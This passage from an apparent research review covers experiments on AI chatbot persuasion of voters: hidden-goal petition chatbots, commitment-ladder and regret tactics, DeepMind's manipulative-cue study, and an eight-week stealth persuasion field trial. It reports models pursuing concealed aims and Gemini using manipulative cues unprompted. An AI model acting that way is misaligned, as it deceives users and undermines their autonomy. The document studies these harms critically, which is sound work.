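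The estimate of 0.43 points is the most reliable one for long political conversations. It comes from by far the largest sample, compares chatbots that differed only in the information they had about the participant, and measures opinions on the issue. It may not apply to a chatbot that has talked with someone every day for a year and has far more information than their age and party. A small effect doesn't make secret profiling acceptable, since Ruth could object to a campaign searching her posts even if the campaign gained nothing from it.

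### Whether a flood of facts respects a voter's reasoning

Suppose Daniel is undecided about rent control and discusses it for nine minutes with a chatbot set up to be as persuasive as possible. It gives him 22 claims in favour, about 15 of them accurate. By the end he supports the policy.

There is a good case that this is rational persuasion. The chatbot gave Daniel arguments, and he may authentically endorse his new belief, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as part of rational persuasion. If AI persuaded mainly by exploiting people's weaknesses, a plain instruction to provide evidence probably wouldn't work so well. The chatbot's one-sidedness is not a decisive objection, since Daniel wouldn't expect a tenants' leaflet to make the landlords' case. He might even end up better informed, since some models in the debater experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders.

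How long the effects lasted also slightly supports this view. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly, so if AI had simply overwhelmed its audience, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. But the share of the effect that remained was at least as large for AI as for the human persuaders.

The first objection is that Daniel may not be able to check the claims he reads. In rational persuasion, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people change their minds only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. Daniel reads a new claim about every 25 seconds. At two minutes per claim, checking a nine-minute conversation would take him 44 minutes. The evidence suggests that people don't manage to check claims in their heads either. In the debater experiments, the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly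 associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Daniel might instead judge the case by how many points there are in its favour. Klenk notes that it can be rational to rely on a rule of thumb if it tracks the thing one wants to know. Among people, this one often does, because someone with a weak case tends to run out of things to say. But a chatbot that can find 20 points for any policy will find them whether or not the policy is good:

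probability of 20 points if the policy is good ÷ probability of 20 points if it is bad ≈ 1

A ratio of 1 means that Daniel learns nothing from the number of points. If the number impresses him anyway, he is misapplying a habit that serves him well with people.

Removing the false claims would solve only part of the problem. If each side of the rent debate has 20 important truths and the chatbot tells Daniel 15 from one side and none from the other, everything it tells him would pass a fact-check. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) classifies this as cherry-picking, a form of political bias, and Rand also warns that accurate arguments can mislead by omission.

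Omissions are hard to police. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which human and AI persuaders tried to steer people towards an answer. Judges who labelled the persuaders' tactics agreed least about which statements were technically true but misleading. These statements still predicted the persuaders' success after controlling for other tactics. However, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained such statements and no false ones, so persuaders who mislead using only true statements seem to be rare so far.

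Daniel can allow for omissions if he knows whose side the chatbot is on, as he would with the leaflet. The most effective prompt in the British experiments made this harder because it instructed the chatbot not to reveal its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the same prompt with a newer model, which moved people by 12.6 points. When participants could first read the chatbot's aim and instructions, it moved them by 6.3 points. The remaining effect is the better candidate for rational persuasion, though some participants may have become too suspicious and dismissed good arguments along with bad ones.

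A large number of facts doesn't by itself make a conversation manipulative. This one would wrong Daniel through a combination of things he can't see: about three in ten of the claims are inaccurate, the other side is missing, and the chatbot is hiding its purpose. The reward model makes the wrong worse because it would select a false claim over a true one whenever it predicted that the false one would change his mind more. Klenk calls this kind of indifference to reasons manipulative.

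A campaign could avoid most of this by stating its aim and making fewer claims, each with a source that voters can check. It would lose some persuasive power, but perhaps not much. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a debater's length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by only about 4 points, from 14.

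## Experiments on political action and manipulative techniques

Most persuasion experiments record what people think at the end of a conversation, but campaigns also need people to act, by signing petitions, donating or voting. Researchers have begun to measure such actions and to examine which techniques chatbots use. Their results suggest that a change of opinion is a poor indicator of whether people will act or which techniques the chatbot used.

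### Real petitions and donations

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report two experiments with 14,779 British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as police facial recognition, the treatment of farmed pigs, and proportional representation. Participants rated the petition and the organisation behind it, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI was instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

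Anyone who then wanted to sign had to open a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second used different prompts, some newer models and two new petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in those six months.

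The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversation added 8p to the average gift. They could also raise 3p for the organisation each time they clicked the screen, up to 100 times. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but that gain depended largely on the child poverty petition. When participants could redirect the money to another charity, those who had heard the AI's case were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation.

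All of this took place in a paid survey, and signing a petition costs much less than spending a Saturday knocking on doors.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

The first experiment compared 15 versions of the chatbot, made by having five models each hold three kinds of persuasive conversation. The versions that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting signatures. The correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rise together exactly. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

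These figures compare chatbots rather than individuals, so a participant whose opinion changed may well have been more likely to sign. The figures are also imprecise, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 with 15 versions, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 with eight strategies. The data therefore provide no evidence of a correlation but do not rule one out.

One prompt told the chatbot to supply facts and evidence about the issue, the approach that had changed opinions most in earlier experiments. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive prompts, but it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, it was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Versions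 of the chatbot that people felt they had learned more from also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but how much people felt they had learned bore no clear relation to signing (−0.15).

The most likely explanation is that the conversations affected people differently. Support rose mainly among participants who had not backed the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the distinction campaigners make between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Supporters already have reasons and may only need prompting, while opponents who hear good arguments may agree a little more but still not care enough to give an email address. The turnout results in Lin and colleagues' American experiment followed the same pattern.

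A campaign could therefore win a close race by talking only to people who already agree with it, and an experiment that measured opinions might show almost no effect.

### Commitment, regret and emotion

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbot one of eight strategies for turning a conversation into a signature:

- help the person plan when, where and how to act (21.2 points)
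- lead them up a ladder of commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge (20.6 points)
- get them to imagine regretting it if they do nothing
- arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images
- describe them as someone who acts on their values
- explain what one person's action achieves
- supply facts about the issue (16.2 points)
- choose freely among all of these (23.7 points)

The four strategies for which no figure is given fell between the facts and the ladder. All eight worked, and the best and worst differed by only 7.5 points.

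Suppose Tom has believed for years that parties should win seats in parliament in proportion to their votes, but has never acted on it. After seven minutes with the chatbot, he signs. In one respect this is less troubling than if the chatbot had changed his mind, because he acted on a belief he already held and still endorses. If the chatbot only helped him plan, it probably increased his agency, as a friend would by asking when he was going to sign.

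The ladder of questions is harder to defend. The chatbot asks Tom whether he cares about fairness, then whether he would like the system to change, then whether he is willing to do something about it. By the end, refusing would feel like going back on his word. But his earlier answers are no evidence that this petition is worth signing, and the researchers used the same ladder for pigs, trees and facial recognition. If Tom signs to avoid looking inconsistent, he acts on a motive he might well reject if he learned that the chatbot had been working towards a pledge from the start.

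Expecting to regret something can be a good reason to avoid it. Someone who would be miserable about missing a registration deadline does well to imagine that misery in advance. But Tom would probably forget within a week that he hadn't signed. If a chatbot leads him to expect lasting regret, his expectation is false, which makes it a faulty mental state in Noggle's sense. Likewise, outrage at conditions on a pig farm may be appropriate if the description is accurate. The researchers asked participants how strongly they had felt such emotions, but the strength of a feeling doesn't show whether it fitted the facts.

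Every one of these strategies, even planning, included an instruction to hide the chatbot's aim, so all of them count as hidden influence by Susser and colleagues' definition. A campaign that dropped the pressure and relied on facts would have kept about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect. The experiment doesn't show how much it would have kept if the chatbot had also disclosed its aim.

### Process harm and outcome harm

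The cloned-voice call giving Ruth a false election date wrongs her even if she recognizes the deception and votes. Researchers at Google DeepMind call this process harm, the wrong done by trying to subvert someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation changes a person's beliefs or actions to their detriment, as it would if the call led Ruth to stay at home.

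In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they tried to measure both in nine experiments on their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. Some considered a public policy, such as high-speed rail in Britain or farm subsidies in India. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Each person gave a starting view from 0 to 100 and then had one of three experiences:

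- In the control condition, they read cards with one-sided arguments and didn't talk to an AI.
- Under non-explicit steering, they talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal but also an instruction not to deceive them or invent information.
- Under explicit steering, Gemini had a hidden goal and an instruction to use manipulative cues to reach it.

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings (such as the news media), casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Afterwards, participants could act on their final view, for example by signing a petition or giving up some of their bonus. The campaign groups and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

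| Share of participants who... | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested their own bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
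| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for switching cover only people who started on the other side. Gemini clearly beat the cards on policy and finance, although the difference in political donations could be due to chance. It had much less effect on health, where Gemini with only a hidden goal was no better than the cards, so success in one field did not reliably predict success in another. The health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing, and participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

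Comparing Gemini with cards can't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a conversation may also persuade people with good reasons. Comparing the two kinds of steering is more informative. Telling Gemini to manipulate people made no reliable difference to any outcome on policy, but on health it raised the share who switched by 14 percentage points.

India's results also differed reliably from Britain's or America's in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and America differed from each other in five. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay, even though fewer of them had become surer of their starting view. These tests pooled the experimental conditions and compared how often people acted, so they don't establish that AI manipulates Indians more easily. The differences may arise partly because people in India sign petitions more readily whatever the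 method, and the policies also varied by country.

### Why more manipulation didn't mean more success

An AI judge searched every Gemini reply in the policy conversations for the eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Gemini was nevertheless hardly more successful under explicit steering.

One reason may be that some cues help persuade people and others backfire, so their effects cancel out. Participants were less likely to adopt Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to fear because participants were already resisting. The researchers also tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the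 links may be due to chance.

The ordinary arguments may have produced most of the effect. Gemini argued for an assigned side in both conditions, and participants rated it almost equally helpful in both, at about 4.2 out of 5.

Measurement error could also hide a real relationship. The judge agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult cases, which people also disagree about.

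Gemini's use of such cues in 8.8% of replies is worrying in itself, because nobody had asked for them and its instructions ruled out deception.

A smaller trial had a similar result about tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone close to them. Each decision had one option the researchers considered best and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself. Participants discussed the decisions with a neutral AI that served their interests, an AI with a hidden aim, or an AI with both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

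In the emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative AI and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial decisions, the rates were about 60% with the manipulative AIs and 28% with the neutral one (36% in the paper's abstract). Adding manipulative tactics to the hidden aim did not measurably increase these rates. In the financial decisions, the tactics may have made the aim easier to detect, since 29% of the people who faced them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose AI had only the hidden aim. At least three-quarters of participants in every group still found their AI helpful.

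This trial has a better control than the DeepMind study, because everyone talked with an AI and only its aims and methods differed. But it was small, nobody lost any money, and none of the decisions was political. It also depends on the researchers knowing which option was best, as they did when one of the products didn't exist. Nobody could label the candidates on a ballot that way.

### Deliberation as a standard

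Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, offer a way round that difficulty. They compare a chatbot's influence with the effect of deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. It has five steps:

1. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens on some policies.
2. The citizens receive balanced briefing materials.
3. They discuss the policies in small groups with people who disagree.
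4. They question experts from competing sides.
5. The organisers poll them again.

The second poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the matter properly. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the process plausibly preserves autonomy because people who change their minds do so mainly by "recognizing reasons they endorse". If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation did, that counts in its favour. Left and right need to agree only on whether the procedure is fair, even if they disagree about which way opinion ought to move.

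The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans discuss these proposals with one of six models, or discuss travel as a control. The chatbots acted as discussion partners and had no side to argue for, unlike Gemini in the DeepMind study. About 44% of the people who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some of them much more than others.

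The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbot conversations did not change it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that a chatbot isn't a fellow citizen, and someone who discusses benefits with a neighbour who depends on them may learn something that a list of considerations can't supply.

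Moving people in the same direction as a deliberative poll is also weak evidence about how a chatbot persuades. If a poll had moved people towards hiring more police, the frightening picture that the campaign sent to Ruth would pass this test, since it pushes her the same way. A chatbot with better or newer facts than the poll's briefing materials could fail it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ, and they advise against training models to match the polls. They had to leave out immigration because too much had changed since the last suitable poll, and circumstances change even faster during an election campaign.

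### Which measure comes closest to autonomy

None of these experiments measures autonomy directly. A petition count records how many people signed, but not whether they signed out of conviction or to escape an awkward conversation. Sabour and colleagues' measure detects damage only where someone knows the right answer. *DeliberationBench* has the most attractive standard, because it starts from a process in which people can examine reasons and reject them. But it compares only average opinions after that process, so it can't show whether any particular person reached their opinion by reasoning.

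DeepMind's count of manipulative cues comes closest, since it is the only measure of how the AI treated the person during the conversation. But the eight cues don't include omitting a fact or hiding a goal, and the judge can't distinguish a justified fear from an exaggerated one without information about how great the danger is. Under non-explicit steering, more than 90% of the replies on policy contained no cue, yet all of them served an aim that the participant couldn't see.

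Christman's test would be a closer measure, and the petition experiments would need only one more step to apply it. Participants signed first and were debriefed afterwards. Researchers could tell every signer how the chatbot had been instructed, then ask whether they wanted to keep their name on the petition or remove it. The two choices would have to be equally easy, because otherwise many people would leave their names on just to avoid filling in another form.

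## A field experiment on hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Outside paid surveys, people are more likely to open a chatbot for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet than for an argument about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot includes arguments for a position during ordinary use without saying so. They compared it with overt persuasion, in which a chatbot openly argues for a position on a set topic. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion changed opinions roughly a tenth as much as one overt conversation did.

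### Twelve weeks with one chatbot

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and file uploads, so that people could use it instead of their usual one. In the summer of 2026 they emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used AI could bring a document in which their old chatbot described their preferences.

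For the first four weeks, participants earned money for tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim. Their average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers wanted participants to get used to the chatbot because a familiar one might persuade people more easily than the unfamiliar ones in survey experiments.

In August they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

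- **Stealth (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it an opening.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation (632 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction either, but in the final survey these people had one overt conversation about universal basic income with a separate chatbot.

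Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it, some people in both parties like it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

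The hidden instruction was in the system prompt under the heading "Private confidential goals". It told the model to support or oppose UBI and to add "one or two sentences" of argument, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted. If Elena, who opposes UBI, asked for help with her household budget after her employer cut her hours, a chatbot told to support UBI would help, mention in passing that some people propose a regular payment to everyone, and give a reason to support it. A second model checked these remarks and cut closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

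### Eight weeks against one conversation

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about guaranteed incomes. The single-conversation group then had its overt conversation while the others chatted about autumn, and everyone answered the questions again.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% range | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
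| Change in support for $1,500 a month (yes or no) | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| 95% range | −1.6 to 3.7 pp | 16.9 to 24.9 pp |
| Typical number of words about UBI in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The stealth effect narrowly passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, but the shift of 1 percentage point could easily be due to chance. Even at the top of its range, the stealth effect would be only about a fifth the size of the overt one. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no sign of one building up. This is reassuring because a chatbot that people use every day, unlike a survey chatbot, can keep repeating itself.

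The comparison favours the overt conversation in one respect, because people answered the questions minutes after it ended, whereas they might have seen a stealth remark weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD overt effect lasted. If about 40% remained after a month, as with GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' large British experiments, the overt effect would be about 0.14 SD, roughly four times the stealth effect rather than ten times.

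### Why the effect was small

The stealth group held 92,308 conversations, about 65 each, and UBI came up in about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home screen, which raised that share to 60% by the end of the experiment.

Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments for the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of meeting at least one real argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who met an argument, dividing by that share gives the average effect on them:

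0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still less than a fifth of the overt effect. If the rarity of arguments were the whole explanation, people who encountered one would have shifted by about 0.36 SD, and the whole stealth group would have averaged about 0.18 SD, five times the actual figure.

The remarks were probably too short. Two sentences about UBI at the end of a budget contain one or two claims, and the British experiments suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by making many claims. More frequent remarks didn't make up for this. The researchers used participants' conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to make them. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions didn't shift any more.

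The effect may also have faded before the final survey. The stealth effect was 0.10 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of that survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had done so within a week. This is weak evidence, because the researchers looked at these groups only afterwards and only about one opening in nine led to a mention of UBI.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same platform. For half of them, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other half got a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. By the final survey, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A chatbot with a concealed aim can therefore persuade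 people when the conversation is about the right subject.

That matters for elections, because a voter who asks a chatbot about the candidates gives it an opening to persuade her. The UBI experiment provides little evidence about such voters. Only 0.7% of the conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, and Velez and colleagues expect that people who raise politics are already engaged and hard to persuade. They may be right, but testing the effect of a hidden instruction to favour one candidate in such conversations would require a separate experiment.

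### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message before they can accept it. A survey experiment guarantees the first step, and a campaign has to pay for it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, added that price to the calculation:

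cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

In their survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 after five weeks. The researchers then spent $199.74 advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. If each conversation had the five-week effect, one persuaded voter would cost $3.68 ÷ 5%, or about $74. Paying people $1 to talk lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through a survey platform lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated $100 for ordinary YouTube advertisements. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives almost the same range, $48 to $75, for the version published in 2026.

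The comparison is generous to chatbots, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They assumed that a chatbot would keep its full survey effect in real life, but that an advertisement would keep only 1%. That was the lowest guess among 12 experts they had consulted, and the median guess was 14%. An advertisement costs about $0.05 per viewing, so the median guess gives a very different price:

$0.05 ÷ (5% × 14%) ≈ $7

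On that assumption, advertisements would be far cheaper than chatbots. The newer models that were more persuasive than a campaign video in Chen and colleagues' later experiments would lower the cost of persuasion by chatbot, but they still couldn't persuade people who never start a conversation.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms also had trouble getting voters to engage with chatbots that text them and can hold thousands of conversations a day, which CBS News describes in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Citing CBS, Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That would be 17 to 34 long exchanges for every 10,000 voters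 targeted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the hard part.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention, but it has the difficulty of persuading users who are there for something else.

Even a message that people receive may change nothing. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact within two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175. The average effect in their own experiments was zero, even though canvassers delivered the message to voters face to face.

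Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by then voters know each candidate's party and have heard both sides. On ballot measures, which have no party label, campaign contact moved votes by about 3 points. But party loyalty may not be the only reason. In *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, Broockman and Kalla tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Their results suggest that voters do respond to information that is new to them.

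UBI is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, so party loyalty can't explain much of the weak effect of stealth persuasion. In a race between two famous candidates, party loyalty would add to the limits already set by rare openings and short remarks, so Velez and colleagues expect stealth persuasion to have even less effect in a prominent election. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) similarly argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that campaign studies testing one element in isolation from the "chaotic din of real-world politics" probably overstate its effect.

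Joshua Kalla is an author of the chatbot experiment, the cost framework and the study of campaign contact, so the agreement among the three is not fully independent. But many other teams ran the 40 earlier field experiments.

### What users noticed

Participants in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They also said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD in each case). These effects are small, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. The stealth group trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, despite saying they were less willing to keep using it.

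Still, participants' opinions of the platform shifted more than their opinions of UBI, which makes this kind of persuasion a bad strategy for a company. Arguing more forcefully would probably make it worse, because people rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than the chatbot that discussed autumn. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company can't easily make persuasion both effective and unnoticed just by changing a chatbot's instructions.

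### How far the result reaches

Several features of the experiment made stealth persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on the topic should be easy to change, the researchers paid people to keep talking, and they added prompts about money when too few conversations touched on the economy. They estimate that reaching the same share of people without those additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

Other features of the experiment limited the persuasion. The only tool was a deliberately restrained instruction. Nobody had steered the models' web searches towards sources that supported the intended view, or post-trained the models to persuade. Such post-training made a considerable difference in the British experiments. Four weeks is also a short time to come to trust a chatbot. And participants had consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them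 on guard.

The experiment also tested only one topic. A company could make its chatbot lean slightly left or right on every subject, which would create many more opportunities to persuade users but also give outsiders many more answers to compare. People quickly noticed when Grok began raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in 2025, but a slight slant across thousands of topics would be harder to notice.

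The experiment also could not measure what happens when users influence one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a simulated network in which a biased AI alters what 60% of users communicate. The network's average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and moved further when the simulated users were less stubborn. The simulation can show only that such an effect is possible, because its designers chose how stubborn the users were.

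A very small effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. If the estimate of 1 percentage point were correct and applied to a vote, a chatbot used by 10 million voters could shift the balance by about 100,000 votes. But the true effect may be zero, and the estimate comes from a question about UBI on which nobody was campaigning for the other side.

### Whether steering that fails still wrongs people

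Suppose Elena's chatbot belonged to a company that secretly wanted to promote UBI. The chatbot helped with her budget, she skimmed the two sentences about UBI, and her opinion stayed the same, so she didn't suffer any loss a survey could measure.

She could still reasonably object, because she came for help with money at a difficult time and the company used her question for its own purpose. People would also object to an accountant who took a political party's money to drop hints to clients, even if no client changed their vote. Google DeepMind's researchers would call this a process harm. It is a manipulative practice by Susser and colleagues' definition, because users of a general assistant can normally assume that it has no "private confidential goals".

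The researchers generated the instructions for and against UBI from a single template and gave each person the side they disagreed with, or a random side if they were neutral. This was good experimental design, but a company that did the same would be choosing arguments without caring whether they were right, which is close to what Klenk means by indifference to reasons.

There is a good argument against treating stealth persuasion of this kind as a serious assault on anyone's autonomy. Newspapers slant their coverage and friends drop hints, and two sentences in 65 conversations is less persuasion than most people encounter in daily life. Elena was also free to ignore them, and her authenticity and agency both survived. The argument is less convincing as an excuse for the company, which had tried to change her mind and failed partly by luck. The same instruction could have worked with a topic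 that came up more often, as the social media pilot suggests.

The 40% who never encountered the topic are a harder case. The company would have had a plan to persuade each of them, including an argument chosen to oppose their view, but never used it. If wronging someone requires an attempt to persuade that particular person, they probably weren't wronged. On Oshana's account they still lost something, because their assistant followed someone else's hidden wishes and they avoided persuasion only because of the subjects they happened to raise. The loss seems slight while they can switch to another chatbot, but they would first have to know they had a reason to switch. As *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out, users can't observe how a company sets an assistant's political behaviour.

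The participants have less reason to complain than a company's customers would, because they had agreed to possible persuasion. The researchers asked them whether the platform felt biased but did not ask whether they minded the hidden instruction.

Whether hidden persuasion is wrong only if it changes people's minds also matters in practice. To detect a shift of 0.034 SD, Velez and colleagues needed 2,566 survey responses and a control group, and only a chatbot's operator can easily create one. If users had to prove that a company had changed their minds before they could complain, they would almost never succeed. The instruction was one paragraph long, and anyone who could read the system prompt would have seen its purpose.

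## Records and audits of what chatbots tell voters

Even without a hidden instruction, a chatbot can give a voter the wrong deadline or sway them so much that their decision is barely their own. Surveys and company records show how many people ask chatbots about elections. In audits, researchers ask chatbots a fixed set of questions and check the replies to find out what voters would be told, but they can't learn from this what voters did afterwards.

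### How many voters ask

In October 2026, about 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, mostly about candidates or issues (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). The survey covered 5,273 adults, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 8% is more than 20 million people.

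Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a higher figure from a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% of whom said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The two figures don't show that use fell, because one measures plans and the other measures actual use. The May pollsters also recruited through online advertisements and text messages, which may have attracted people comfortable with technology. Caucus AI argues that even a small group could decide a close race, but only 9% of voters who hadn't chosen a party expected to ask a chatbot, which weakens the argument.

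Company records give much smaller numbers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week. About 5.75% touched on politics in a broad sense, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for.

These small shares are compatible with the surveys, because surveys count people and records count conversations. Suppose every user has 200 conversations during a campaign and asks about the election in one of them:

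share of users who asked = 100%

share of conversations about the election = 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5%

Anthropic's spokesperson also dated the 0.01% figure to late September, more than five weeks before the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day, about ten times the September share.

The number of people who ask chatbots for a voting recommendation depends on what counts as asking. *Who should I vote for?* (2026), New York Times reporting reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, includes an interview with Chris Johnson, a Georgia Republican who asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. He never asked whom to vote for, but he wanted the answer to help him decide. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) provides a rough check on Anthropic's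 figure. It uses a narrower definition of politics, which covers about half a percent of American conversations in April and May, and finds that 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. That is about 0.015% of all American conversations, close to Anthropic's figure, although the data also come from Anthropic and the 3% includes political advice of any kind.

Many more voters read AI-written answers on search pages, without opening a chatbot. In the May poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results.

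### Error rates from 0% to 36%

In an early 2024 test reported by PBS, more than half of chatbots' answers to election questions were inaccurate. More recent audits found lower error rates, but the rates vary widely, largely because the auditors asked about different things.

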